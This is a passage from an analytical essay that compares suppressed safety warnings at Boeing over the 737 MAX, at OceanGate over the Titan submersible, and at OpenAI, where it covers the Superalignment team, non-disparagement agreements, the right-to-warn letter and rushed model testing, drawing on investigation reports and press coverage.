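Before this program, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt directly with a contact at the agency. Under the program, Boeing's managers screened what its representatives sent to the FAA, so the agency had many fewer inquiries to handle. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that under the old one, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for not making the decisions the FAA would have made. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare Boeing's certification of its own work to AI companies writing and applying their own safety rules. Boeing's representatives,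 however, were applying the government's rules.

There is a reasonable case for delegation. Regulators around the world delegate because a manufacturer's engineers know the product best, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, but they were mostly flying designs that the FAA had certified before the program took effect. The committee examined only Boeing's version of the program, so its findings do not show that delegation fails everywhere.

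In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing the agency's staff objected to its planned reorganization. They told the head of aircraft certification that assuming a company would always judge its own compliance correctly "contradicts human nature", and that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe designs. The FAA went ahead with the reorganization that July.

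### Five warnings at Boeing

The earliest warning came in November 2012, when a Boeing engineer emailed two of the company's test pilots about a simulator test in which MCAS activated when it should not have. A pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic", because by then the airplane was going too fast to recover. FAA guidance lets designers assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew about it. Boeing did not revise its assumptions about reaction times or tell the FAA or the airlines about the finding. Boeing later said that no rule had required it to share the documents.

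Boeing's documents call the test a "slow reaction time scenario", so the pilot may have delayed on purpose. Even if the delay was deliberate, the company knew that a crew slower than the guidance assumed could lose the airplane.

In December 2015 an authorized representative asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". The committee found that Boeing did not investigate the concern thoroughly enough. Boeing kept the single sensor, and the FAA did not hear of the question.

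Three months later, on 30 March 2016, Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer more at low speed, so that the airplane would meet the FAA's stall requirements. Hours later Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed to this did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the redesign's approval with Forkner's request.

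Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Teal told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a pilot had called a slow response catastrophic. He said he had relied on the program's engineers, and described his authority over them by saying "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me".

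In June 2016, MCAS worked against a test pilot who was trying to trim the MAX, or balance it so that it holds its attitude. An authorized representative then raised the danger of faulty sensor readings, and another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague answered, "I don't think this is safety", but added that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up in "a large mistrim", which is roughly what happened on both flights that crashed. Boeing concluded that there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. The colleague had described the hazard accurately but, as with NASA's "turnaround" label for foam strikes, had put it in a category that did not require anyone to remove it.

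The fourth warning concerned the authorized representatives. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of those who answered perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Teal and Leverkuhn knew of the survey and told the committee they did not regard undue pressure as a significant problem. A whistleblower gave the committee the results.

On 9 June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the MAX factory in Renton, Washington, emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 program, to warn that schedule pressure was damaging quality. "Frankly right now all my internal warning bells are going off," he wrote, adding that he hesitated to put his family on a Boeing airplane. Campbell met him five weeks later. Pierson, a retired naval officer, testified that he told Campbell the military would have stopped production over such problems, and that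 Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept raising the production rate and rehired retired workers to keep the line moving.

Lion Air's airplane crashed three months after that meeting, but the crash is only loosely connected to Pierson's warning. He was worried about how Boeing built the MAX, while the committee traced both crashes to the design of MCAS and faulty sensor readings. The Lion Air sensor was a refurbished part that a mechanic had fitted the day before.

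### Silence, secrecy and concealment

No authorized representative appears to have broken a rule by not telling the FAA about the simulator test, the single sensor or the repeated activations. The FAA asked representatives to judge whether a design complied with its regulations, and no regulation required them to report a concern. Those who raised these concerns told their colleagues, who explained them away.

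Information also failed to pass between parts of the FAA, an example of what Diane Vaughan called structural secrecy. The agency's test pilots in Seattle knew about the redesign because they took part in flight tests that it affected, but they did not tell the office that oversaw Boeing or the group that set pilot training.

Boeing's handling of another safety feature is harder to excuse. The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the software tied the alert to an optional display, so more than 80% of the fleet had no working alert. Boeing discovered this in August 2017. An authorized representative agreed to put off the repair until 2020, when Boeing planned to launch another version of the airplane. Boeing drafted a notice to its customers but never sent it, and gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as though it worked. By the time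 of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 airplanes with the fault. The alert was not officially critical to safety and would not have disabled MCAS, but it would have given pilots a reason to distrust the sensor.

Barkett and colleagues count the MAX as a case of normalization of deviance, and write that Boeing assessed each change to MCAS and found it acceptable. The committee's finding that Boeing did not repeat its failure analyses for the 2016 redesign contradicts this. NASA's engineers also had a series of damaged parts to examine and get used to, while the MAX had been in service for only 17 months when the first one crashed. The findings do not establish amoral calculation either. The 2013 minutes show that staff misdescribed MCAS to avoid cost, but not that they thought it was dangerous. Hiding a system from the regulator for commercial reasons also prevents the regulator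 from discovering that it is dangerous, whether or not the people hiding it know this themselves.

Some warnings reached the FAA but did not change its decisions. The committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists over the MAX's rudder cables and over lightning protection on Boeing's 787. In a draft survey that the FAA's aviation safety staff answered between October 2019 and February 2020, 69% said they were comfortable reporting safety concerns, but 49% believed that the agency would not address them. Only a quarter of the staff responded, and people with grievances may have been more likely to reply. The results still suggest that staff who kept quiet did so more often because they expected no action than because they were afraid.

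### A forecast of 15 more crashes

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive to airlines about false nose-down movements, having deleted a reference to MCAS from the draft. In December 2018, its staff estimated that if Boeing never fixed the software, the MAX would have 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years, in a fleet the agency expected to reach 4,800 airplanes, according to Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). The committee puts the expected toll at more than 2,900 deaths. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

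The forecast was an average over the life of a much larger fleet, which may explain why officials thought they could wait. If the risk is the same for every airplane in every year, the rate is

15.4 ÷ (4,800 × 45) ≈ 0.00007 fatal accidents per airplane per year.

If 400 airplanes were flying in the 132 days between the two crashes, that accident rate implies about a 1% chance of another fatal accident in the period. Officials who expected a fix within months could have considered this tolerable, but it was very high for an industry in which only one US airline passenger had died in an accident in nine years.

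The estimate was probably also too low. An event with a 1% chance can happen, but a crash within five months suggests that the rate was wrong. By December 2018, the FAA could learn from two flights on which a bad sensor had set off MCAS. One crashed, and the other survived with the help of a third pilot, whom most flights do not carry.

Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX as soon as it had the estimate. Marco Eagle reports that he said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer fatal accidents. Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns* reports that the FAA rejected the charge that it had not taken the accidents seriously, and pointed to its emergency directive and a second risk analysis completed two days after the Ethiopian crash. Between the crashes, the FAA had repeatedly said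 that it lacked the data to justify grounding the airplane. It was thus asking for proof that the airplane was unsafe, although its job was to require proof of safety. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

The estimate may not have gone far up the FAA's chain of command. A year after staff produced it, Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the committee that he was not familiar with its details. An expert panel of the National Academies of Sciences later reviewed the FAA's method for such estimates and made 13 recommendations. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that the FAA declined to discuss the 2018 estimate with the panel.

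### Boeing's position and the agreement with prosecutors

Boeing maintained that it had followed its safety processes, and that both it and the FAA had thought it right to remind pilots of existing procedures before updating the software. In January 2019 it wrote to the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manual were still valid, and asked the agency to require only that pilots read printed material about the system. On 1 March, nine days before the Ethiopian airplane crashed, the FAA warned Boeing that reading material alone might not be enough.

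Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee largely accepted this and took it as evidence that the regulations were flawed, because a compliant airplane model had crashed twice in five months.

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States but agreed to defer prosecution for three years. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Most of the money was compensation for airlines, $500 million was for the families of the dead, and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. The department said that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it.

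The charge against Boeing gives a much narrower account than the committee's. The plan of June 2013 predates the deception that Boeing admitted, and the simulator finding circulated among engineers whom the charge did not mention. Prosecutors charged only one person, Forkner, over the crashes. They said he discovered the redesign in a simulator in November 2016 and kept it from the FAA, while his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about it. A jury acquitted him in 2022.

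### The door plug and speaking up at Boeing

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Nobody died, and eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, found that workers at the Renton factory had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. Because no one had recorded the removal, no one inspected the plug after it was closed.

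In its final report in 2025, the Safety Board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight. It also faulted the FAA for not making Boeing correct "repetitive and systemic" lapses in the process for removing parts. Workers had repeatedly failed to follow a written rule, which is deviance in the popular sense. Factory workers told investigators that they felt pressure to work too fast and were given jobs they were not qualified to do. Pierson had warned Campbell about schedule pressure and quality at the same plant in 2018.

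An expert panel that Congress ordered after the MAX crashes published its report the following month, in February 2024. It had done most of its work before the blowout, so hindsight did not shape its interviews. The panel described a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company on safety. Employees were unsure which of several reporting systems to use, and some doubted that the systems would protect them from retaliation. In June 2024 David Calhoun, then Boeing's chief executive, admitted to a Senate subcommittee that managers had retaliated against people who raised concerns.

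The panel also examined the Boeing employees who do certification work for the FAA. Boeing had reorganized their management since the MAX crashes, and the panel judged that this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But retaliation was still possible, it said, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first.

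## The Titan submersible: a dismissed inspector and ignored hull data

OceanGate, a small company in Everett, Washington, took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in the Titan, a submersible that no country had registered and no outside body had approved. On 18 June 2023 the Titan imploded on its way down, killing all five people aboard, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, OceanGate's co-founder and chief executive.

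Five years earlier, Rush had asked his director of marine operations to inspect the Titan, then fired him after reading the report. Most of the evidence comes from two American investigations, the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) and the National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025).

### A hull with no standard to meet

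The Titanic lies about 3,840 meters down, where the pressure is about 5,550 pounds per square inch. Builders of deep submersibles typically use a steel or titanium sphere because a sphere distributes the load evenly, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*. Rush wanted to carry five people and launch from a wide range of ships, so he chose a cylinder of carbon fiber, which is lighter than either metal. The cylinder was five inches thick, with a titanium ring glued to each end and a titanium dome bolted to each ring.

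OceanGate at first planned to have the Titan classed by a classification society, a private organization that sets standards for vessels, reviews the plans, watches the critical tests and surveys the finished vessel. The NTSB listed nine other crewed submersibles that could reach 4,000 meters. All nine operated under a classification society's review or a military standard, and none carried more than three people. There was no recognized standard for carbon-fiber hulls, but the societies have a procedure for owners to prove that a new technology is seaworthy.

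OceanGate's own tests suggest this would have been hard. The company wanted a hull that would last for 10,000 dives and could reach 6,000 meters with a safety factor of 2.25, meaning it should fail only at 13,500 meters. A contractor's analysis predicted failure at about 13,200 meters. But in June 2016 a one-third scale model imploded at about 4,200 meters, only 9% deeper than the Titanic wreck.

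### The inspection report

David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, was an experienced submersible pilot. He had often taken safety concerns to the director of engineering, who, according to the U.S. Coast Guard, tended to respond with hostility. The engineers were about to hand the first Titan over to Lochridge's staff when Rush asked him to inspect it.

His report of 18 January 2018 listed 26 items that needed correction or further attention and warned against using the submersible in trials until the company had dealt with them. In the pieces trimmed from the ends of the cylinder, he saw "very visible signs of delamination and porosity". Delamination is separation between the layers of carbon fiber.

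Rush and Lochridge met for two hours the next day with the director of engineering and two other staff members, and Rush recorded the conversation. Lochridge argued for more testing of the hull. Rush told him that he clearly did not have much confidence in the engineering. Four days later OceanGate fired Lochridge. Its letter gave the technical disagreement as the reason, saying that he and Rush were "at an impasse" over the hull and that termination was "the only option". The U.S. Coast Guard found that OceanGate never formally answered the inspection report or acted on it.

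Lochridge had also objected to Rush's plan to test the hull at the Titanic's depth with people inside. That June, OceanGate sent the Titan to 4,000 meters without a crew before anyone dived deep in it. This was more cautious than the plan Lochridge had criticized, but one successful dive could not show how many more the hull would survive.

### The letter from the industry

In early 2018, specialists on the submarine committee of the Marine Technology Society, an international professional body, drafted a letter to Rush expressing "unanimous concern" about the Titan. They wrote that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could have consequences "from minor to catastrophic" and damage the whole industry. More than 20 people signed the letter. The society's rules prevented it from sending the letter officially, but Rush received a copy and called the person who had initiated it.

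One signatory told Rush that OceanGate's website strongly implied that the Titan was classed. Rush answered that classing was "too expensive" and "not doable". OceanGate then changed the website to call the Titan an "experimental submersible". In a 2019 blog post, the company instead justified going without classing by saying that surveyors came once a year at best and could not ensure that an operator followed its own procedures. This is true, but it is a reason to check operations as well as the hull. Lochridge, in testimony reported by South Carolina Public Radio (2024), attributed the lack of classing to "cost cutting" and a wish to reach the Titanic quickly and start making a profit.

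OceanGate also avoided government inspection. Since 1993, US law has counted any submersible under 100 gross tons that carries even one paying passenger as a small passenger vessel. OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists" and gave them chores such as cleaning the submersible. An operations technician who had served in the Coast Guard told Rush that changing people's title did not change their legal status. According to the technician, Rush said that if the Coast Guard became a problem, he would "buy himself a congressman". The technician resigned.

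### A complaint that stalled at two agencies

On 6 February 2018 Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. He filed the complaint under the Seaman's Protection Act, which forbids retaliation against seamen who report safety problems. An OSHA investigator wrote to him the next day to arrange an interview.

The law allowed OSHA to rule on Lochridge's firing, but only the Coast Guard could examine the hull. OSHA says it "promptly referred" the safety allegations to the Coast Guard, according to The Pulse of NH's *OceanGate whistleblower says he had ‘no confidence’ in development of Titan sub*. The Coast Guard found that OSHA's investigator had e-mailed an officer who no longer handled such cases, and that he never received the message. He did receive other OSHA messages, which he forwarded to his successor. In August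 2019 OSHA sent the Coast Guard lists of its cases that showed OceanGate's as "Open" one year and settled the next, but nobody followed up on the case. Lochridge did not contact the Coast Guard himself.

In June 2018 OceanGate sued Lochridge, partly for sharing confidential information with OSHA. The company relied on an agreement he had signed when he was hired. OSHA's investigator regarded the lawsuit as "a big red flag", but he had a backlog of cases. The Coast Guard concluded that OSHA collected evidence from both sides but never started investigating. OSHA says it followed its normal process. That December, Lochridge withdrew his OSHA complaint under a settlement. GeekWire's *OceanGate whistleblower David Lochridge at Coast Guard hearing* reports that the settlement also required him to drop his countersuit.

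Fortune (2024) reported that Lochridge testified the deaths might have been prevented if OSHA had looked into his concerns. The U.S. Coast Guard called the case a "missed opportunity" and said that early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or abandon its Titanic dives. OSHA could have ruled in Lochridge's favor on the firing without anyone testing the hull. The misdirected e-mail, in which OceanGate played no part, therefore probably mattered more than the stalled retaliation case.

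### The crack in the first hull

In December 2018 Rush dived alone to 3,939 meters. The hull's sensors each recorded 153 acoustic events, but the company announced that the dive had "completely" validated its engineering. In April 2019 Rush took three other people to 3,760 meters. One of them, who owned another submersible, heard noises he later compared to gunshots. He wrote to Rush that the noises suggested a flaw in one area of the hull that was getting worse under pressure, and asked what would make Rush stop. Rush replied that he was planning up to five more dives to gather acoustic data.

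Tony Nissen, the director of engineering, had been at the meeting with Lochridge in January 2018. Now he told Rush that the hull was flexing too much, and he refused to approve an expedition to the Titanic. Rush scheduled more test dives. On 29 May 2019, while preparing for one, a pilot shone a light into the gap behind the hull's lining and found a crack. It ran about four feet along the cylinder and a third of the way around it.

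Nissen said the hull could no longer be used. According to a former manager, Rush wanted to grind out the crack, repair the hull and dive again within three weeks to show journalists that OceanGate was still operating. A trainee pilot told investigators that staff had to keep the crack secret. In June the company wrote to customers that the expedition would not go ahead because the operator of its support ship had withdrawn. The operator had in fact raised concerns about Canadian law, but the letter did not mention the crack.

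OceanGate fired Nissen in July. He says Rush told him that board members blamed Nissen for the hull and that one of the two men had to leave. The damaged hull was tested in a pressure chamber in October, and OceanGate reduced the hull's rated depth to 3,000 meters. Rush disclosed the deterioration in January 2020, when he told a reporter that the tests had shown signs of fatigue.

### What the company did with the data

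OceanGate's next director of engineering suggested making one of the new hulls from titanium. The chief operating officer replied that Rush would consider only carbon fiber. A new analysis predicted that the cylinder would fail at about 7,500 meters, but a scale model imploded at 2,800 meters in July 2020. Engineers stopped the test of another model at 2,500 meters because it was about to fail. Both models had wrinkles in the carbon fiber. OceanGate then switched to curing the hull in five one-inch layers and built it at full size without first trying the method on a scale model. The finished hull survived a pressure test at a simulated 4,200 meters.

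The firm that analyzed the design did not model how repeated dives would weaken the hull. When it asked OceanGate about this, the company answered that its monitoring system would detect damage as it grew. The system counted "hits", bursts of sound that could indicate tiny cracks. After 30 hits on a dive, the pilot's display turned yellow, and after 50 it turned red. OceanGate had based these levels on the cracked hull and the failed models. Engineers wanted an audible alarm, but Rush refused.

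An engineer at the University of Washington testified that the hull data could help a company decide, between dives, whether to retire a hull, but that the system was not designed to predict a collapse during a dive. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that OceanGate had never tested whether the system would give enough warning to surface.

On 15 July 2022, at the end of the 80th dive in OceanGate's log, people inside the Titan and in a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. The sensors recorded a burst of sound and a sudden change in strain, the slight stretching and squeezing of the hull under load. The company told customers that the hull had shifted in its metal cradle. Rush looked at the data and told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens". The Titan made two more trips to the Titanic and one shallower dive that month.

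OceanGate had plotted strain and depth separately against time, but the NTSB plotted strain against depth, a standard way to test how a material responds to load. Until the bang, strain had risen in a straight line with depth. On the next three dives, readings from some gauges departed from that line near the surface but not in deep water. This fits a delamination that reached the end of the cylinder, because the separated layers would move independently until the pressure squeezed them together.

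The warning display was less helpful. It did not count acoustic hits at the surface, where the NTSB thinks the damage probably occurred. Three of the eight acoustic sensors registered nothing on any of the 2022 dives for which data survive, and the engineering director told investigators he had not known. No pilot aborted a dive because of the system.

For part of the winter, the company left the Titan uncovered in a parking lot in Newfoundland, where any water in the hull could have frozen and expanded. In 2023 a ship towed it across about 2,900 nautical miles of open ocean, whereas on earlier expeditions it had traveled on deck. The NTSB could not determine whether the storage or the towing damaged the hull further. The Canadian investigators thought it more likely that damage had accumulated with each dive.

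By June 2023 this hull had reached the Titanic 13 times, an even shorter record than the shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger. Such a record is even less reassuring when damage accumulates, because each safe dive may have left the hull weaker.

### Drift or suppression

In 2018 and 2019 OceanGate mostly practiced suppression, in which someone with power stops others from pressing a warning. Lochridge's detailed written objection reached the chief executive, Rush, intact. Rush understood it well enough to say what they disagreed about, and he ended the dispute by firing Lochridge. NASA's managers also overrode engineers, but the agency's acceptance of O-ring damage rested partly on analyses that the engineers had written and signed. Nobody told those engineers to keep the erosion secret, whereas OceanGate told its staff not to disclose the crack.

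The response to the bang in 2022 is closer to normalization of deviance. Rush had a harmless explanation for it, looked at the data and treated further dives as a test, and the Titan came back from those dives. OceanGate had also set a tolerable number of cracking sounds, much as NASA had set a tolerable depth of erosion. But the decision to keep diving was largely Rush's own, and the record contains nothing like NASA's formal reviews.

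The earlier firings probably made this easier. In 2019 Nissen's refusal led to extra dives. Before those dives the pilot found the crack, and OceanGate cancelled the expedition. The engineering director in 2022 was a software engineer who had taken the post after the new hull was built. He left in 2023, and nobody replaced him. At NASA or Boeing a dismissed critic would have left behind colleagues who understood the hardware, but OceanGate had three directors of engineering in seven years. No regulator with a file on the hull was there to ask what had happened to the objection.

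Rush risked his own life on the last dive, which is evidence against amoral calculation, at least in its simplest form. He could still have suppressed warnings, because a man who sincerely trusts a hull can fire the people who don't. His customers had less information than he did. The U.S. Coast Guard found that he had misrepresented the Titan as indestructible on the basis of unconfirmed safety margins.

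Former employees described a "toxic" company where managers ignored concerns about the design. Staff on the final expedition told investigators that safety was a priority. The greatest hazard they identified was the small boats that carried people to and from the Titan's launch platform.

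## OpenAI, 2023 to 2025: staff warnings and the agreements that discouraged them

Until May 2024, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, asked departing employees to sign agreements promising never to criticize it. Its documents allowed it to cancel equity they had already earned if they refused.

No public investigator has published an account of OpenAI comparable to the reports on the shuttles, the 737 MAX or the Titan. The record consists of a few documents, statements by named people, and press reports based on anonymous sources. Most of the named critics had already left the company when they spoke. OpenAI holds most of the evidence that could confirm or refute their claims.

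### What the board knew about safety

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business and could fire its chief executive, Sam Altman. The independent directors held no equity, so they had no financial reason to hurry. But they relied on Altman and his staff for information, much as NASA's safety reviewers relied on the engineers whose work they checked.

The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving no examples. Fortune (2025) attributes the firing to concerns about his leadership and his communication with the board, particularly on AI safety. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and OpenAI reinstated him within a week.

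Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to fire Altman, explained her reasons in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well those processes were working. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused it. Both statements could be true, because a director can stop trusting a chief executive's reports on safety without believing that any product is dangerous. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot see how the lawyers assessed Toner's complaint.

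The journalist Keach Hagey gives two examples in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman. In late 2022 Altman told the directors that a joint safety board run by OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three disputed additions to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Toner asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and OpenAI's directors learned of this only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway. The India test has better support because Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to the New York Times in June 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it.

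Ilya Sutskever testified in 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He confirmed that, while he was the company's chief scientist and a director, he had written a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He sent it only to the independent directors because he feared that Altman would make the discussions disappear if he heard of them. But most of his material came from one colleague, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and within days of the firing Sutskever joined the staff in calling for Altman's return.

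The weakest evidence is a Reuters report, published the week Altman was fired, that researchers had written to the board to warn about an AI breakthrough. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and an unnamed source told another outlet that the board had received no such letter. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, cited the report in a 2024 letter to Altman.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. That amount would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. The promise was therefore narrower than a commentary at Lawfare, a website on law and national security, suggests when it describes it as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources.

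Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. On 17 May Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" (Associated Press, *Former OpenAI leader*, 2024). The Decoder reported that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes had to fight for computing power. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quoted his best-known charge, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

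The following week Kahn reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised computing power and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

Leike knew firsthand about his team's difficulties and his own arguments with the leadership, but he had less direct knowledge of why the leaders decided as they did. The Lawfare commentary infers that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. The leaders may instead have thought that products should get priority for scarce chips, or that other teams could do the research. Whatever their reasons, they had heard Leike's objection. He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor that seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 after similar safety concerns, according to The Decoder.

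### Equity in exchange for silence

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. Because the company was private, employees could turn these units into cash only when it arranged a sale. On 17 May 2024, the day of Leike's posts, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement to sign that contained a lifelong promise not to disparage the company and forbade them to reveal that the promise existed. If they refused, they could lose the vested units they had already earned or be excluded from later sales.

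Altman answered the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in any document and that he had not known about it. On 22 May Piper published documents that made his denial harder to believe. Altman had signed the papers that gave the holding company the power to cancel equity, though his signature does not prove that he had read the clause. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling a departing employee about the condition. The next day OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

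This is the best-documented episode of the period, because the evidence includes the company's own documents and Altman admitted that the clause existed. The documents do not show how many people kept quiet because of it, and those who signed were not allowed to disclose that they had signed. OpenAI said it never carried out the threat, but the threat alone may have kept people quiet. At General Motors, a rumor about what the lawyers wanted was enough to stop employees from taking notes.

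Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement when he resigned in April 2024, which put at risk equity that the New York Times valued at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Few people would risk that much to criticize a former employer. He kept the equity after OpenAI changed its policy.

The agreements made it costly for former employees to take a warning to the press or the public after OpenAI had rejected it. They did not stop current staff from passing warnings up inside the company, because they applied to people who had left.

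### The right-to-warn letter and the Senate hearing

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. They wrote that employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements allow them to raise concerns only with the companies that may be ignoring the problem. They added that whistleblower laws offer little help because those laws cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks are not yet regulated. Boeing's authorized representatives were in a similar position, because no rule required them to report what they had learned about MCAS.

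The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization
- to support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

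Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five of the former employees gave their names: Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. All four current employees signed anonymously. The other two named signatories were Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar, who had left it. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

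OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the group had called the company reckless without giving many details. The signatories could reply that they were complaining about confidentiality agreements, but readers still could not judge whether the dangers were real. The letter is good evidence that staff felt unable to speak, but it does little to establish any particular safety failure.

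In its *Raising Concerns Policy*, published later, OpenAI tells staff to speak up about serious health or safety risks even when no law is involved. The policy has separate procedures for misconduct and AI safety concerns, prohibits retaliation, and covers reports to outside bodies. Its text addresses several of the letter's demands, although OpenAI itself applies the policy.

On 17 September 2024, Toner and Saunders testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Saunders, a researcher at OpenAI for three years, said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said the company had put fast deployment ahead of rigor, and that he had resigned because he no longer trusted it to make responsible decisions on its own. Toner said her time on the board had taught her how fragile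 a company's internal safeguards are when money is at stake. The day before the hearing, OpenAI announced that its safety committee would become an independent board committee that excluded Altman and could delay releases.

Both testified under their own names about things they had seen themselves, which makes their accounts stronger evidence than most press reports. Nobody has published records that would test Saunders's claim about the access controls, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, was also worried about theft. He had sent the board a memo saying that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024 and said the reason was that he had leaked information, not that he had written the memo. He disputed this.

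A similar dispute arose in 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers. The company told The Wall Street Journal that they had mishandled sensitive information, and the researchers rejected that explanation (*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). OceanGate's dismissal letter gave the technical disagreement as the reason, so investigators did not have to infer it. An accusation of leaking is harder to assess because the company can't prove it publicly without revealing what it says the employee leaked.

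### Testing to a launch date

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could converse aloud, on 13 May 2024. That July the Washington Post reported, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted, that safety staff had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the launch date. An anonymous member of the team that assessed catastrophic risks said the tests had taken one week, which was enough to complete them, but admitted that the time had been squeezed. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Fortune (2024) later reported that the tests had taken nine days, also citing unnamed sources. In the Post article, Saunders described a wider pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but he had left OpenAI in February and did not witness the tests in May.

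The reports roughly agree on how long the tests took, and the company's own tester acknowledged the pressure. Whether the haste mattered is less clear. In August 2024 OpenAI published an assessment that rated GPT-4o "medium" for catastrophic risk, a level at which its rules permitted release. Longer testing might have produced the same rating, and no report identified a dangerous ability that the testers had missed. NASA engineers could compare the damage on each returned booster with what the design allowed, but testers who run out of time can't know what the unfinished tests would have found.

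The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing time further, giving some testers days where they had once had months. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, replied that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and he could point to better automated tests. But a release without an accident after a shortened test also sets the kind of precedent that made the next decision easier at NASA.

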